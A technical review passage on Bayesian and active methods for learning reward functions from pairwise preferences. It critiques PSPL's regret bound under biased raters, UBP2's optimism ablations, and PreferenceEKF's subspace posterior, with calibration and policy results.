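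Careless answers (low b) average out over many comparisons, but a rater who is wrong about what matters (low k) brings the same error to every answer. Suppose a weight has a prior variance of 1 and k = 2. Even unlimited comparisons from this rater leave a standard deviation of 0.45 on the true weight, because they reveal only the rater's own weight. With 25 raters whose errors are independent, the standard deviation would fall to about 0.1, but adding raters would not help if they all had the same bias.

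If k is known, the learner can allow for this bias by keeping its posterior wide. But Agnihotri and colleagues acknowledge that k is very hard to estimate from one rater, since all the answers reflect a single draw of the errors. They argue that a rough value is enough, because PSPL still beat its competitors when they gave it the wrong k. However, the offline rater in that test had a k of 1,000, so its weights were almost exactly the true ones. The test therefore shows the effect of setting k too low for a good rater. It is more dangerous to set k too high for a biased rater, because the posterior then becomes narrow around the wrong reward.

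### What the Bayesian guarantee leaves out

Ignoring logarithms, the theorem says that the final policy's expected shortfall is at most of order

√(δ₂ · S²AH³ / T),

with high probability, where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and H the number of steps. The factor δ₂ is the chance that a policy estimated from the offline data is poor, and it falls exponentially with the number of offline comparisons.

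This guarantee cannot hold for every dataset. Agnihotri and colleagues say that low coverage weakens it, but the formula contains no measure of coverage. A million comparisons of the same two trajectories would make δ₂ very small, even if the best policy follows an unseen third trajectory. The bound also goes to zero as T grows for any fixed k, even though a biased rater's answers cannot reveal the true weights.

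The formula for the rater's error rate also probably has a misprint. As printed, the rate falls as the rater becomes *less* knowledgeable, while the related proof for single-step problems has the opposite sign.

The experiments are more limited than the theorem. On two small control problems, RiverSwim and MountainCar, PSPL had lower regret than two earlier online methods, one of which received no offline data. PSPL's regret fell further with more offline comparisons and a more competent rater.

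For image generation, PSPL started from 50,000 human comparisons and got a higher final score than the other competitor. A simulated expert based on two automatic image-scoring models gave the online answers, and the same scores measured the result. The experiment used 100,000 online rounds for each group of prompts, so it gives little evidence about how PSPL performs when comparisons are scarce.

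### Optimism in acting as well as asking

When an agent can try out behaviours, optimism can guide its actions as well as its questions. If the agent overrates a behaviour, it will soon try that behaviour and a comparison can correct the mistake, whereas an offline policy gets no such correction.

*UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) adds a bonus for uncertainty about rewards, dynamics and future value when planning each action, and chooses questions about segments whose predicted reward and uncertainty are both high. On ten simulated robot-arm tasks with scripted answers, success averaged over training was 76.1%, compared with 62.6% without any optimism and 69.3% with optimistic planning but ordinary questions. Removing only the planning bonus for uncertain rewards lowered it only slightly, to 75.5%. The choice of questions therefore mattered much more than seeking uncertain rewards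 while acting, although these ablations used only five runs per task.

### Tracking a posterior in 200 dimensions

To choose good questions, the learner needs a posterior it can update after every answer. Retraining an ensemble each time is slow, and a full covariance matrix is large even for a small network. A reward network with 17 inputs and two layers of 64 units has about 5,400 weights, so its covariance matrix has 29 million entries.

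Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, track only 200 directions in the space of weights, which reduces the matrix to 40,000 entries. Their method, PreferenceEKF, first trains the network briefly on eight comparisons and finds the main directions in which the weights moved. It then keeps a normal distribution over positions along these directions and updates it with an *extended Kalman filter*, a standard method for tracking a changing quantity from noisy measurements:

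new mean = old mean + gain × (actual answer − predicted probability).

The gain is large when the weights are uncertain and the predicted probability is sensitive to them. An answer that the model predicted with near certainty has almost no effect. Each update uses only the newest comparison.

The approximation has two weaknesses. It treats everything outside the 200 directions as certain, and it assumes the same noise variance, 0.07, for every answer, although the true variance of a 50–50 vote is 0.25. Suppose a reward gap has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 before one vote. The exact posterior has a mean of about 0.41 and a variance of 0.83, but the filter gives about 0.87 and 0.62. The filter therefore updates too much on close contests. Zhou and Biyik found the method sensitive to its noise settings.

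### Better posteriors or better questions?

Zhou and Biyik compared PreferenceEKF with an ensemble of five networks, dropout, a Laplace approximation, and *last-layer MCMC*, which draws samples from the posterior over the network's final layer. On 12 simulated control tasks, each method received 60 comparisons after the initial eight. These comparisons were either random or *active*, meaning the learner picked those with the highest information gain.

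The score is the log-likelihood of held-out answers, averaged over the course of learning and normalised. The table shows how far active PreferenceEKF led each active competitor and how much each method gained from active questions.

| Method | PreferenceEKF's lead | Gain from active questions |
|---|---|---|
| PreferenceEKF | – | 0.01 (p = 0.077) |
| Last-layer MCMC | 0.01 (p = 0.064) | 0.03 (p < 0.001) |
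| Ensemble | 0.05 (p < 0.001) | 0.12 (p < 0.001) |
| Laplace | 0.21 (p < 0.001) | 0.04 (p = 0.011) |
| Dropout | 0.25 (p < 0.001) | −0.02 (p = 0.825) |

PreferenceEKF clearly beat three of its four competitors and matched last-layer MCMC, which took 780 minutes compared with PreferenceEKF's 12. But choosing questions actively made no significant difference to PreferenceEKF, so its efficiency comes mainly from its learning method rather than the choice of questions. It often led before the first question, possibly because the other methods had overfitted the eight initial comparisons. The ensemble gained the most from active questions, and with random ones it would have trailed PreferenceEKF by about 0.16.

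The rule for choosing questions also matters. Asking about the pairs with the most unpredictable answers worked worst overall. Unlike information gain, this rule does not subtract the aleatoric part of the uncertainty, so it wastes questions on pairs that divide people evenly.

A script generated all these answers, including some deliberate mistakes. With crowd-sourced human preferences, none of the methods predicted held-out answers well, and none did better with actively chosen questions than with random ones. Zhou and Biyik suggest that the raters had conflicting preferences, which a single reward function cannot represent.

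### What calibration measures

A model is *calibrated* if answers it predicts with 80% confidence are correct 80% of the time. Zhou and Biyik measured calibration with the expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, and the Brier score, the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities. On one walking task with three runs, PreferenceEKF had the lowest calibration error and the second-lowest Brier score, behind the active ensemble. Across all 12 tasks, PreferenceEKF and last-layer MCMC were the best calibrated.

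This is encouraging, but neither measure tests the spread of the posterior's predictions, which pessimism depends on. Both use only the average prediction, so a posterior whose models split evenly between 95% and 5% gets the same score as one whose models all predict 50%.

Two votes on the same pair could distinguish the two posteriors. The votes should agree about 90% of the time under the first posterior but only 50% under the second. Zhou and Biyik list such *joint* predictions as future work. The held-out pairs also came from the same datasets as the training pairs, so calibration has the same coverage problem as held-out accuracy.

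### Whether better posteriors gave better policies

Zhou and Biyik then trained policies offline on the learned rewards. The methods differed greatly in how well they predicted preferences, but the resulting policies performed about equally well overall. They did as well as policies trained on the true reward, or slightly worse.

One explanation is that policy training used the average reward across the sampled models and ignored their disagreement, so a posterior that was better mainly because its spread was more accurate could not have shown that advantage. The training algorithm, implicit Q-learning, also learns only from actions in the dataset, which leaves a policy less room to exploit reward errors. When the data are mostly expert behaviour, such an algorithm can do well by imitation, almost regardless of the reward.

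A more informative experiment would subtract a multiple of each posterior's standard deviation from the reward, measured relative to a common baseline, and use a training algorithm that can move further from the data. Sim-OPRL's final step already works this way, but Pace and colleagues tested it only with an ensemble. Replacing the ensemble with PreferenceEKF's posterior would show whether a better estimate of uncertainty improves the final policy, the choice of questions, or both.
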